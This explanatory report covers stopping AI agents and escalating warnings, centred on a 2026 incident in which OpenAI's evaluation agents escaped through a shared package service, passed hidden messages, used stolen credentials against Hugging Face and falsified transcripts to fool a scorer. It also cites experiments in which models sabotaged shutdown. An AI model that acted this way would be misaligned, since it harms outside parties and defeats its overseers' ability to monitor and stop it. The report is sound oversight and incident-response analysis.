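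The responder may not be able to revoke all the credentials, however. One OpenAI agent used a stolen administrator token to create a new Artifactory user, and revoking the agent's original credential would not by itself remove that user. Other credentials belonged to outsiders. OpenAI began revoking affected credentials on 19 July but had to ask Hugging Face to revoke the Hugging Face ones, as Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face had already done so.

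**Freezing one agent** keeps its memory and unfinished work intact for investigators. The trade publication TechTarget describes a "session quarantine", which suspends a conversation or a queue of transactions without crashing the agent. TechTarget suggests disabling the agent, revoking its tools and putting its open sessions on hold if a support agent issues refunds outside the company's policy. The responder should also check whether the company's scheduling software reassigns a frozen agent's tasks. If a malicious customer message misled the first agent, the next one may make the same mistake after reading it.

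**Stopping a workload** removes a whole group of agents but not what they left behind. On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face user credentials and posted them on a message board that agents had improvised inside Artifactory. Agents in later evaluations could find the credentials there, so ending the first evaluation would not have been enough. Someone also had to copy the board for the investigation and then clear it.

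**Cutting the network** can come too late if the agent has already started something running outside it. In May, in a separate research workload, an OpenAI agent set up a small proxy (a program that passes on internet traffic) on Hugging Face's own servers. Cutting the network at OpenAI's end would not have shut that proxy down. A cut can also lock out the responders and stop logs from reaching storage, unless they have a separate connection.

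**Withdrawing the model** is the broadest way to stop a system, and a company may have to do it because it lacks a narrower option. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

Companies can combine narrow and wide halts. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Development continued, but OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments with limited tools and network access. Later that month, it tightened permissions across its research systems and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement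 learning (training by reward), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The ways to halt a system also depend on who runs each part of it. A developer can access most of its own system, but the retailer rents its model. According to Perez, the company that deploys an agent typically controls the agent's tools and perhaps the server that runs its program, while the model's provider controls the model and its servers. The retailer's responder cannot switch off the model, but she can disconnect the retailer's agents from it. If the provider switches off the model, the retailer's program keeps running, and requests it has already sent may still go through.

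### What a safe state looks like in practice

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state". As Perez points out, the Act doesn't define that phrase, so each company has to work out what it means for its own agents.

A halt can become dangerous after it appears to have succeeded, as a railway accident in Quebec shows. On 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic. He applied too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes, which a running locomotive kept under pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the derailment and fire killed 47 people.

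Some agents, like that locomotive, prevent harm only while they are running. Suppose one of the retailer's agents puts a hold on suspicious orders, and the warehouse ships every order that has no hold. If a responder freezes this agent, the warehouse will ship fraudulent orders all night. A safe state would require the warehouse to stop shipping unchecked orders, or a clerk to take over the checks.

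Half-finished actions are the more common difficulty. Engineers can keep a restarted agent from paying a refund twice by giving every refund a unique number and having the payment service reject any number it has already processed. Other actions need a reversal, which the engineers should write beforehand. An email to a customer can't be reversed, so the safe state has to include having a person write to apologise.

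The responder must also keep the evidence. When OpenAI took the compromised Artifactory service offline on 5 July, it preserved the service's storage. Cutting the power can corrupt the logs, as Perez notes, and it does not undo messages and payments already sent.

### Why one switch is not enough for many agents

Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop, using an escalator, a chemical plant, a railway and a group of AI agents.

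An escalator has a red stop button that anyone may press. Anyone can see the danger, and stopping is usually safe. The retailer's original refund agent was fairly similar, since removing its access to payments would end most of the danger at once.

A chemical plant cannot stop abruptly because the running process keeps heat and pressure under control, so trained operators shut it down in a set order. The retailer's stock-ordering agent has a similar problem. Suppose it has reserved 400 sofas from a supplier that treats silence as acceptance. If the responder cuts off the agent's email before anyone cancels the reservation, the supplier will deliver the sofas.

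On a railway, stopping one train endangers the train behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's rule book of 1898 told the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay detonators on the track. These small charges exploded under the next train's wheels to warn its driver. The retailer's agents also depend on each other. If the responder freezes the refund agents and does nothing else, the complaints agents will keep promising refunds that nobody sends.

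A group of AI agents can be hard to stop because different companies may control its parts, halting one part leaves others running, and the agents may find a way around the halt. A single button for the whole group would have to stop every part in the right order and confirm that each had stopped. Perez argues that there should be a way to stop the system at each point where someone could halt it, and that the parties who control those points should agree on a plan in advance.

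Events in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack support this argument. OpenAI meant most of its agents to be isolated from one another, but it gave them access to the same package service. On 5 July it took that service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over two days it removed the shared credential from new research workloads and blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents found a new way to leave messages for each other, by writing them into folder names.

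The halt had worked while the service was down, but the repairs closed only the routes OpenAI knew about. The agents that found the new route ran on a model that had trained while the earlier message board existed. Some 1,200 agents eventually took part in the exchanges, and about 700 joined the attack, so freezing any one of them would have made little difference. Perez remarks that the incident revealed a place to intervene that was missing from his own list: the channel the agents used to communicate.

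### Keeping the switch independent of the agent

The experiments Perez collects give good reason not to rely on instructing the agent to stop when asked, although this is cheaper than building separate controls. In more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task in up to 97 per cent of runs, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Most models resisted more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

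Those scenarios were artificial. In a benchmark of ordinary, harmless situations, the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16 per cent, among the lowest for the kinds of misbehaviour measured. But a company has little reason to accept even that rate, because ordinary software can cut off the agent without its cooperation. TechTarget recommends placing the shutdown switch outside the agent's software and reasoning, so that the agent cannot ignore or disable it.

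The switch also has to keep working when other systems fail. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage* describes how a new monitoring service took down the control plane, the software engineers use to start and stop programs, in most of OpenAI's large computing clusters. A company that sends halt commands through its control plane could be unable to stop its AI systems if a new monitoring service caused a similar failure.

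TechTarget advises that an agent enter a locked or limited mode if the switch loses contact with it. Under a similar railway rule in 1898, a driver who heard a detonator and received no further signal had to treat the silence as a danger signal.

### How many actions an agent completes before the halt

Even a reliable switch works only after somebody has decided to use it. The earlier formula for delay had no separate term for triage, which can take longer than anything else:

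N = r × (t_detect + t_triage + t_decide + t_execute),

where N now counts every action completed before the halt, good or bad, and r is the rate of all actions.

The retailer's fifty agents together take 100 actions a minute. Suppose a bad software update affects all of them. The monitor takes 10 minutes to raise an alert, the responder takes 30 to investigate, her manager takes 5 to decide, and the halt takes 5 to reach every agent. The agents complete 100 × 50 = 5,000 actions in those 50 minutes. If the responder investigates after the halt instead of before it, the delay falls to 20 minutes and the agents complete 100 × 20 = 2,000 actions.

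Execution time is often the easiest to shorten. If each agent checks for a stop order only every five minutes, some will run for five minutes after the decision. TechTarget recommends sending the order to the agents instead, which can take a fraction of a second. That would prevent up to 500 actions at the retailer.

Halting agents before triage delays legitimate work, and a wider halt delays more of it. Suppose five false alarms a day look serious enough to justify a halt, and each takes half an hour to clear up. If the responder stops all fifty agents each time, and together they take 100 actions a minute, she delays 5 × 30 × 100 = 15,000 legitimate actions a day, about a tenth of their total. If she freezes only the agent that triggered the alert, she delays 300. A company that can freeze single agents can therefore reasonably act on much weaker evidence. But if the fault affects all fifty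 agents, freezing one leaves the other 49 running while she investigates.

Monitors that predict trouble could speed up detection, though perhaps not enough for a person to act in time. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor flagged about 95 per cent of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. At two actions a minute, that gives less than two minutes' warning, so only an automatic halt could reliably use it.

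Real agents may be slower than the invented ones and still act too fast for their overseers to stop them. Investigators recovered about 17,600 agent actions from the Hugging Face campaign, which lasted roughly four and a half days, according to Dubach. That is an average of about 2.7 actions a minute, so a 50-minute delay would have allowed only about 136 actions. OpenAI's delay was far longer. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and that the internal alert that led the company to its own agents came on 19 July. By then Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion by itself.

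### When someone misuses or steals the power to stop

These delays are a reason to give many employees the means to halt an agent. But each additional person can make a mistake, act out of spite or lose a password, and halting all of the company's agents could do as much harm as many of the faults a halt is meant to prevent.

Public transport operators have long dealt with misuse of stop controls. The British train operator Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Hiding a stop control prevents some misuse, but it also keeps it from people who need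 it.

In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, built to reprogram the controllers responsible for a safe shutdown. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An attacker with more serious aims than a prankster could similarly take over the retailer's stop controls and disable them before committing a fraud, or use them to halt the agents that check for fraud.

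Perez recounts a case in which a stranger took control of an agent without a password, by changing his display name to match its owner's. On his orders, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges. The retailer should therefore handle stop orders through a separate program rather than accept them as chat messages to the agent. The program should verify who sent the order and whether that person may halt that particular agent, and then carry it out.

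An account with stop controls should have permissions scoped to the halts its holder may order. It should not be able to read customer records, change an agent's instructions or delete logs. Someone who stole the account could then interrupt some work but could not use it to take money or data. The accounts also have to be inaccessible to the agents, because OpenAI's agents found and used credentials that other people had left exposed.

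For the widest halts, such as stopping every agent, the retailer could require two people to approve, so that one stolen account would not be enough to trigger one. Waiting for the second approval delays the halt, and if it takes five minutes, the fifty agents complete another 500 actions. The rule can also prevent the halt if someone doesn't answer. If each of two named people has a 90 per cent chance of answering within five minutes, both will answer only 81 per cent of the time. If any two of three people may approve, the chance of getting two answers rises to 97 per cent (3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³). That assumes their absences are unrelated, which is doubtful at three in the morning, when all three could be asleep, so at least one of them should be on the night shift.

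The responder should be able to freeze the worst-affected agents on her own authority while she phones a colleague for the second approval on the rest.

The company should also keep a record of every use of a stop control. TechTarget advises logging which switch someone used, when and why, and which users and services it affected. This record helps expose a thief or a malicious employee. It also protects an honest responder who froze an agent over what turned out to be a product recall, because it preserves what she knew when she acted.

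## How does a warning reach someone who can order a stop?

The on-call responder at the furniture retailer can freeze one agent on her own. To stop all fifty, she needs a second approval, and to keep them off through a weekend sale, she needs an executive willing to lose the sales. Those people aren't watching the monitor, so her warning has to reach them, and anyone who relays it can shorten it, delay it or decide not to pass it on.

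### One alert, from the monitor to the board

An alert might report that a refund agent has opened 90 customer records in an hour but handled only 20 refunds. The responder receives those two counts, the agent's number and the time. The alert does not include what the agent did with the records, or that eleven other refund agents have opened almost as many, just under the monitor's limit. The responder can keep the warning from going any further by marking it as a false alarm, as most alerts are.

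She reads the log instead, and finds that the agent has been pasting customers' home addresses into an unknown delivery firm's web form. She freezes the agent, declares an incident and phones the incident lead, who takes charge of the response. She tells him that one agent leaked some addresses and that she has stopped it. She has checked only ten of the 90 records but doesn't mention that in the hurried call, so he could now close the incident as contained.

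By four o'clock he has learned that twelve agents did the same thing after an engineer changed their instructions at noon, and that about 600 addresses have leaked. He suspends all the refund agents. The complaints agents have the same new instructions, so he writes to the chief operating officer, the executive responsible for the agents, and recommends stopping everything overnight. His message is three lines long and leaves out that nobody knows who runs the delivery firm's website. She can refuse the wider halt and can also decide that the board need not hear about the leak before its next meeting.

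The board's risk committee meets six weeks later. Like every earlier message about the leak, its papers are accurate but incomplete. They list 41 security incidents for the quarter, including the leak, with 40 closed on time.

Three people could have stopped the warning before it reached the directors. If each of them recognises a grave warning and passes it on 90 per cent of the time, the committee hears of 73 per cent of grave warnings (0.9³). At 80 per cent each, it hears of about half. The calculation treats the three judgements as independent, but the incident lead relies on the responder's summary, so if she plays a warning down, he probably will too.

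### Severity levels and time limits

Companies try to take some of this discretion away with severity levels, grades that fix in advance who must hear of an incident and how soon. By a common convention, level 1 is the gravest. The retailer might use these:

| Level | Test | Who must hear, and by when |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | One agent, and the retailer can undo the harm | Incident lead, by the next morning |
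| 2 | Several agents, lost money, or a cause still unknown after 30 minutes | Incident lead within 15 minutes; chief operating officer within an hour |
| 1 | Harm that nobody can undo, an agent that gets round a control, or a halt that fails | Incident lead and chief operating officer within 15 minutes; chair of the risk committee the same day |

The leak is level 1 as soon as one address gets out, because nobody can undo the disclosure. Under this table, the committee's chair would hear about it that evening.

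The tests mostly concern effects because the responder usually sees them before knowing the cause. An unexplained alert moves up a level because finding the cause can take a long time, as it did with the warnings OpenAI's staff saw between May and July 2026. Anyone may raise the level, but lowering it should require a second person and a written reason. The time limit should run from when the alert appears. If it ran from when someone confirmed the problem, a doubtful alert could wait for hours without breaching any limit.

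Time limits also add up. If the responder, the incident lead and the chief operating officer each take 15 minutes, the fifty agents complete 4,500 actions before anyone orders the wider halt.

Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, want banks to settle the same things before an incident: a named person with authority to stop a failing model, the conditions that trigger the decision, and a tested process for shutdown and reporting. They warn that decisions tend to stall when a committee shares responsibility for them and speed matters. They work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks, but the advice is sensible. They also observe that a kill switch has no practical value if managers won't disable a system because essential work would stop with it. So the incident lead's three-line message to the chief operating officer should have included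 how many clerks could take over the refunds that night.

Some warnings start outside the company. The retailer rents its model, so the vendor may notice a fault first. Duffus and May recommend contracts that require a vendor to report incidents promptly and to pass on complaints that suggest a problem with the AI. Without such a clause, whether a warning reaches the retailer may depend on the vendor's goodwill.

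### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

None of this helps when nobody regards a message as a warning. Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million after its staff failed to act on 97 internal emails, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings in this order, which settled its case with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator.

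Knight sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges through an automated system, SMARS, which split each large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. Like an AI agent, SMARS acted without approval of each step. For a New York Stock Exchange programme that was to begin on 1 August, Knight wrote new code for SMARS and reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005 it had moved the counter that made Power Peg stop once an order was complete, and had not retested the function. In the days before the launch, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so.

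From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, SMARS processed some orders for pre-market trading. Between then and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of Knight staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled".

Then the eighth server began sending child orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering over 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. When the orders stopped, Knight was net long about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It eventually lost roughly $10 million for each minute of trading.

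Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody treated them that way. Staff generally did not review such messages when they arrived, and Knight had no procedure for using them to monitor its systems. The emails also went to a group, which makes it easy for each recipient to assume that someone else will look. The wording may have made things worse, because anyone who remembered that Knight had abandoned Power Peg nine years earlier could have read "Power Peg disabled" as normal.

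The SEC concluded that a procedure for bringing these emails into Knight's monitoring could have prevented the disaster. That is plausible, though someone would still have had to trace the error to the eighth server within an hour and a half. A cruder rule would have kept the order router disconnected after any unexplained error before the market opened, until somebody explained it. Staff could have followed that rule without first diagnosing the error, but Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

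The failure to pass the news up the firm was only part of the problem. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring screen did not show the limit or give automated alerts, and because the account collected positions from several sources, they could not quickly tell where the positions came from. So a warning can reach senior people within minutes without leading to a halt if they can't tell what it means and have no rule for acting when they don't know.

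### Counts and single events

Directors mostly see summaries, and a summary of metrics can hide one grave event because it shows how a system usually performs. The retailer's fifty agents take about 13 million actions a quarter, so 600 leaked addresses amount to less than 0.005 per cent of them and would not visibly change a chart of error rates.

A report of a single event should set out what happened, whom it harmed, what is still running and what nobody yet knows, and state any decision that is needed. The writer should take the most care over the unknowns, because the responder and the incident lead left them out of their messages. Metrics remain useful for showing slow changes that no single report would reveal, such as a rise in failed halts over a year.

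In March 2012, five months before the failure, Knight's chief executive signed the annual certification of the firm's market controls. He had received a report signed by eight senior employees, who all believed that Knight complied with the rules. In October 2011, a trading desk had mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not broadly consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. A full account of the October loss might have been more likely to prompt that question than the signed report was.

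Many boards do not even have metrics on AI. In the *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025) by NACD, the US association of company directors, 62 per cent of 146 respondents said their board had set aside time for all its members to discuss AI, but only 6 per cent had established metrics for management's reports. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026) reports that most boards discuss AI only occasionally. Directors may also hear little about any subject between meetings, since 53 per cent of those in Corporate Board Member's *2026 WDT Report* (2026) do not often receive real-time data.

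Regular reporting doesn't guarantee scrutiny either. According to Georgia CEO's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026), 95 per cent of chief information security officers update their boards regularly, but directors mainly listen. The survey covers cybersecurity, where reporting to boards has had years to mature.

Many of the staff who would have to report a serious AI incident are not confident that their organisation could explain it. In February 2026 ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, polled 681 of them in Europe. ISACA's *Most organisations cannot say how quickly they could halt an AI system* reports that 42 per cent were confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to its leaders or to regulators, and only 11 per cent were completely confident. One in five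 did not know who would ultimately be accountable if an AI system caused harm. The Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit* describes a survey of 950 business leaders by the accounting firm Grant Thornton. One in five organisations had tested a plan for responding to AI incidents, while 48 per cent had a written plan that they had never tested.

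None of these figures measures how often a real AI incident reached a board, and several come from firms that sell advice on the problem. They are decent evidence that companies have not prepared a way to escalate warnings, but weaker evidence about what happens when someone has to escalate one.

Public information about AI developers covers the two ends of the chain better than the middle. OpenAI's 30-minute target for its new monitoring tools concerns the first handover, from the software to the safety and security teams. At the other end, many frontier developers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Gomez and colleagues explain that signatories must assign responsibility for assessing whether they manage systemic risk adequately, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. These assessments are closer to Knight's annual certification than to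 a phone call about a leak, so a board could receive all of them on time and still first learn of a particular incident from the press.

### Why internal audit reports to the board and to management

Everyone who passed the news along at the retailer ran the agents, responded to the incident or answered for the results. Boards depend on similar people for most of what they know about AI. A survey in *Governance of AI* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) found that boards had strong contact on AI with the chief executive and technology executives.

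Internal audit gives directors the account, separate from management's, that Schuett wants them to have. The head of audit typically deals with management on daily matters such as budgets and access to records, but takes her findings to the board. If she reported only to management, the chief operating officer who refused the wider halt could also decide whether the directors learned of the refusal. But managers are the ones who could repair a broken stop control, and if she reported only to the board, the repair might wait weeks for the next meeting.

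The success of internal audit's reporting line to the board depends a good deal on the people involved. Tapestry Networks' *The evolving role of internal audit* (2026) records discussions between internal audit executives and the directors who chair audit committees at large US companies. One chair writes each head of audit's annual appraisal with the committee, which makes it harder for management to punish an unwelcome finding. Several participants described a norm of "no surprises", under which audit raises problems early and directly. Susan Coleman, who heads internal audit at GoPro, said that once there is trust, "we're ready to tell the audit chairperson things that aren't on the deck".

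Trust takes time to build, though, and a company can't create it by changing reporting lines. Another audit executive at the same meetings said he sometimes has to choose his words carefully to preserve the relationship with management. An auditor who softens a finding for managers may find it awkward to give the board a harsher version.

Auditors can also check the escalation chain. Gomez and colleagues rate such governance audits as the cheapest kind and the slowest to go out of date. The retailer's auditor could pick ten of last quarter's 41 incidents and compare the first log entry for each with what the chief operating officer eventually read. For the leak, she would find the 80 unchecked records within an hour.

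### Routes past the line manager

Safety staff usually have no direct line to the board. If the incident lead closes the matter and the responder thinks he is wrong, she needs a way to escalate her concern without his permission.

She could take it to a safety committee, a standing group with members from several departments, most of whom did not make the decision she is questioning. But a committee that meets on Thursdays can't stop an agent that is leaking addresses on Monday, so it is better suited to disputes about closed incidents, lowered severity levels and recurring risks. For incidents still under way, the retailer should name one person outside the responder's reporting line who can order a halt, and put that person's number on the night shift's contact sheet.

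Anonymous channels are for staff who fear the consequences of speaking up. An outside firm often runs the phone line or web form and gives each report a case number, so that an investigator can ask questions without learning who sent it. The report should go to the head of audit or a director, because the sender isn't protected if it goes to the department it concerns. Assurance staff are often easy to identify even when they report anonymously. If only one responder was on duty when the agent opened the 90 records, anyone who reads the complaint can tell that she wrote it. Even when the complaint doesn't reveal who she is, someone may be able to identify her from the incident system's access log.

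For that reason, the promise not to retaliate matters more to her than anonymity. A protected disclosure is a report that an employee may make through a recognised route without being dismissed or demoted for it, and some statutes give this promise legal force. To be useful, the retailer's own policy has to name the people who may receive such a report and allow the responder to show them confidential logs. It should also cover honest mistakes. The engineer in Schuett's example, whom a research lead threatened to fire, could not have been certain that the model was seeking power, so she would have risked her job by reporting it under a policy that protected only correct warnings.

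A direct route could also deliver some of the 27 per cent of grave warnings that the chain lost in the earlier calculation. If it delivered half of those, the board would hear of about 86 per cent of grave warnings instead of 73. The gain shrinks if both routes end with the same executive.

### Does more escalation bury executives in noise?

Executives can fairly object that if staff escalate more, senior managers won't be able to pick out the warning that matters. This is clearly true of raw alerts. If the monitor wrongly flags one action in 200, the retailer's fifty agents produce 720 false alerts a day, or about 21,600 a month, against perhaps one real attack. A chief operating officer who received them all would soon ignore them, as Knight's staff ignored their emails.

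Filtering alerts reduces false alarms but can also block warnings of real attacks. Suppose the responder passes on one false alert in a hundred, and the incident lead passes on one in twenty of those. The chief operating officer then gets about 11 false alarms a month. If the responder and the incident lead each recognise a real attack 90 per cent of the time, she hears of 81 per cent of the attacks.

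Now suppose the retailer tells the incident lead to escalate when in doubt. He passes on one false alert in ten and 98 per cent of the real attacks that reach him. She gets about 11 more false alarms a month and hears of 88 per cent of the attacks, nearly one more a year than before. At ten minutes each, the extra false alarms take up about 22 hours of her time a year, which seems less harmful than another leak of 600 addresses.

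The objection does hold if the extra calls make her less attentive. If her chance of acting on a real warning fell from 95 to 85 per cent, she would act on about 75 per cent of all attacks, slightly fewer than the 77 per cent before the change. These numbers are invented, and a company would have to measure its own, for example by mixing drills in with the real alerts. But the example shows that "escalate when in doubt" is good advice only up to a point, which depends on how the person at the top copes with interruptions.

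A company can send fewer alerts without losing warnings. Knight's 97 emails had a single cause, so monitoring software could have merged them into one alert with a rising count, sent to one person who had to answer it. Many of the remaining messages are requests for permission. A responder who may freeze an agent herself doesn't need to interrupt the chief operating officer first, and a note about an agent that has already stopped can usually wait until the end of a meeting.

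## What happened when OpenAI staff saw the warnings in 2026?

OpenAI's staff had three warnings before the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and a fourth after the attack had ended. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August mostly covers how the agents escaped, but it also gives the dates when employees noticed something and briefly describes what they did next.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has released. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. Agents that were supposed to work alone left each other messages in Artifactory, the shared package service. They also exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet and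 used credentials they found there to enter other companies' systems.

### Late May: a team sees disallowed internet access

On 26 May, agents first used Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed several cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. Agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers 46 days later.

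OpenAI doesn't identify the team, or say whether the team told anyone or who could have stopped the runs. Whoever is in charge of a training run can normally end it, so somebody probably could have stopped them, but the team that noticed the problem may have had no say over the run.

The delay may also have made the later attack more likely. The research model behind most of the attack was still in training at the time, and training can reward such shortcuts. OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply during one of the training runs that contributed to this model. A stop in May would have delayed training somewhat, but it might have kept the model from learning this behaviour.

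### 27 June: on-call staff advise against a stop

On Saturday 27 June, a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something inside its research network was checking computers for open connections. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The responders therefore knew the most important facts two weeks before the attack. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped.

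OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. Perhaps the activity looked normal, since ExploitGym asks agents to hack. A responder who sees a refund agent probing the company's network knows at once that something is wrong, but when agents in a hacking test do it, the responder has to work out whether they are still hacking the right target.

It is also unclear who decided to let the evaluation continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff "determined" that it could, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that they "decided" it. OpenAI itself used the word "advised", which suggests that they made a recommendation to someone else. If the on-call staff made the decision, they had the authority to stop the evaluation and chose not to, and clearer criteria might have changed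 their minds. If they only advised, an unnamed person made the decision, perhaps after hearing only a short summary.

The responders may not have investigated thoroughly enough. Agents had created two administrator accounts on Artifactory the evening before the alert, but OpenAI doesn't mention anyone discovering such an account until 5 July. By then agents had been running their own commands on the service for six days. A halt on 27 June would have come before any of those commands.

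### 5 to 7 July: a halt, a repair and a restart

OpenAI's staff finally intervened because the agents caused an outage. Late on 4 July, a US public holiday, the agents' heavy traffic made Artifactory unavailable. The next day responders investigated and found that agents had gained administrator-level control. The responders opened a security incident and took the service offline. They had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

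According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not then know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. But the company's responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen an agent using it in May. The leaders knew that agents had broken into a service, and they had it repaired quickly and reported the flaw to the service's maker, JFrog. If they had known about the board, they might have asked why agents in separate tests were working together and whether they would try again.

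OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, explains that rebuilding Artifactory also cleared the message board. OpenAI had preserved the old storage, but anyone who looked at the new service would have found nothing unusual.

Agents were on the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. OpenAI explains the restart less than any other decision in the incident. It does not say who approved it, what tests the repairs had to pass, or whether anyone objected.

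### 8 to 13 July: no alert during the attack

OpenAI describes no alert between the restart and 19 July. Before the incident, it had used chain-of-thought monitors on many of its most advanced training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. Staff could have learned that something was wrong when network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet on 9 July, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the block alerted anyone.

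The researchers running ExploitGym could presumably have ended it at any time during these days. But the monitoring systems failed to alert them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is believable because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One reasoned that using a leaked credential against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then continued. But OpenAI made the estimate after tuning its monitoring methods to recognise the behaviour in this incident. A page might not have been enough, either. On 27 June, responders successfully investigated an alert and still advised against a stop.

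Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. The attack had already weakened around the start of 12 July, when a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment. The outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research could not find out why, and OpenAI does not explain it. This was the biggest interruption of the attack, but its cause may have been unrelated to the attack.

### 16 to 29 July: how long the full halt took

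Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had entered its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Nobody at OpenAI yet knew that its own agents were responsible.

At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, the cybersecurity monitoring tool reported unusual activity involving Artifactory accounts. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and created another administrator account. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the delay staff spent investigating and how much they spent getting a decision.

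On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own breach, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running at all.

That still did not stop the research model everywhere. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving its model family, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model itself. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, the company found and shut down another saved version from the family, one that had been getting little traffic. A company can only halt the copies it knows about, so it needs a complete list of where each model is running as well as a way to shut them down.

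The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends. OpenAI doesn't say whether this affected which staff were available or how carefully they looked at the alerts.

During the July response, teams reported regularly to executives, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversaw the company's review. OpenAI does not say whether the executives or the committee had heard of any of the earlier warnings. In the technical report, it admits that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary it published the same day, it wrote "should have", which concedes a failure.

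### What METR and Redwood Research could establish

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining how the agents behaved. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how quickly the agents organised themselves. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. When agents found a way into Hugging Face on 11 July, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the board soon took part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the others.

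Some agents refused, and OpenAI's summary quotes several of them. But according to a later letter from Congress, none of the agents alerted a human. A refusal therefore helps a safety team only if the team's monitors detect it.

The investigators also found that agents had tampered with the records of their own actions. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. These were small experiments, and the agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, not people. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts it gave the investigators, unless the monitors read a different record. Staff who rely on such logs would need to know whether that is the case.

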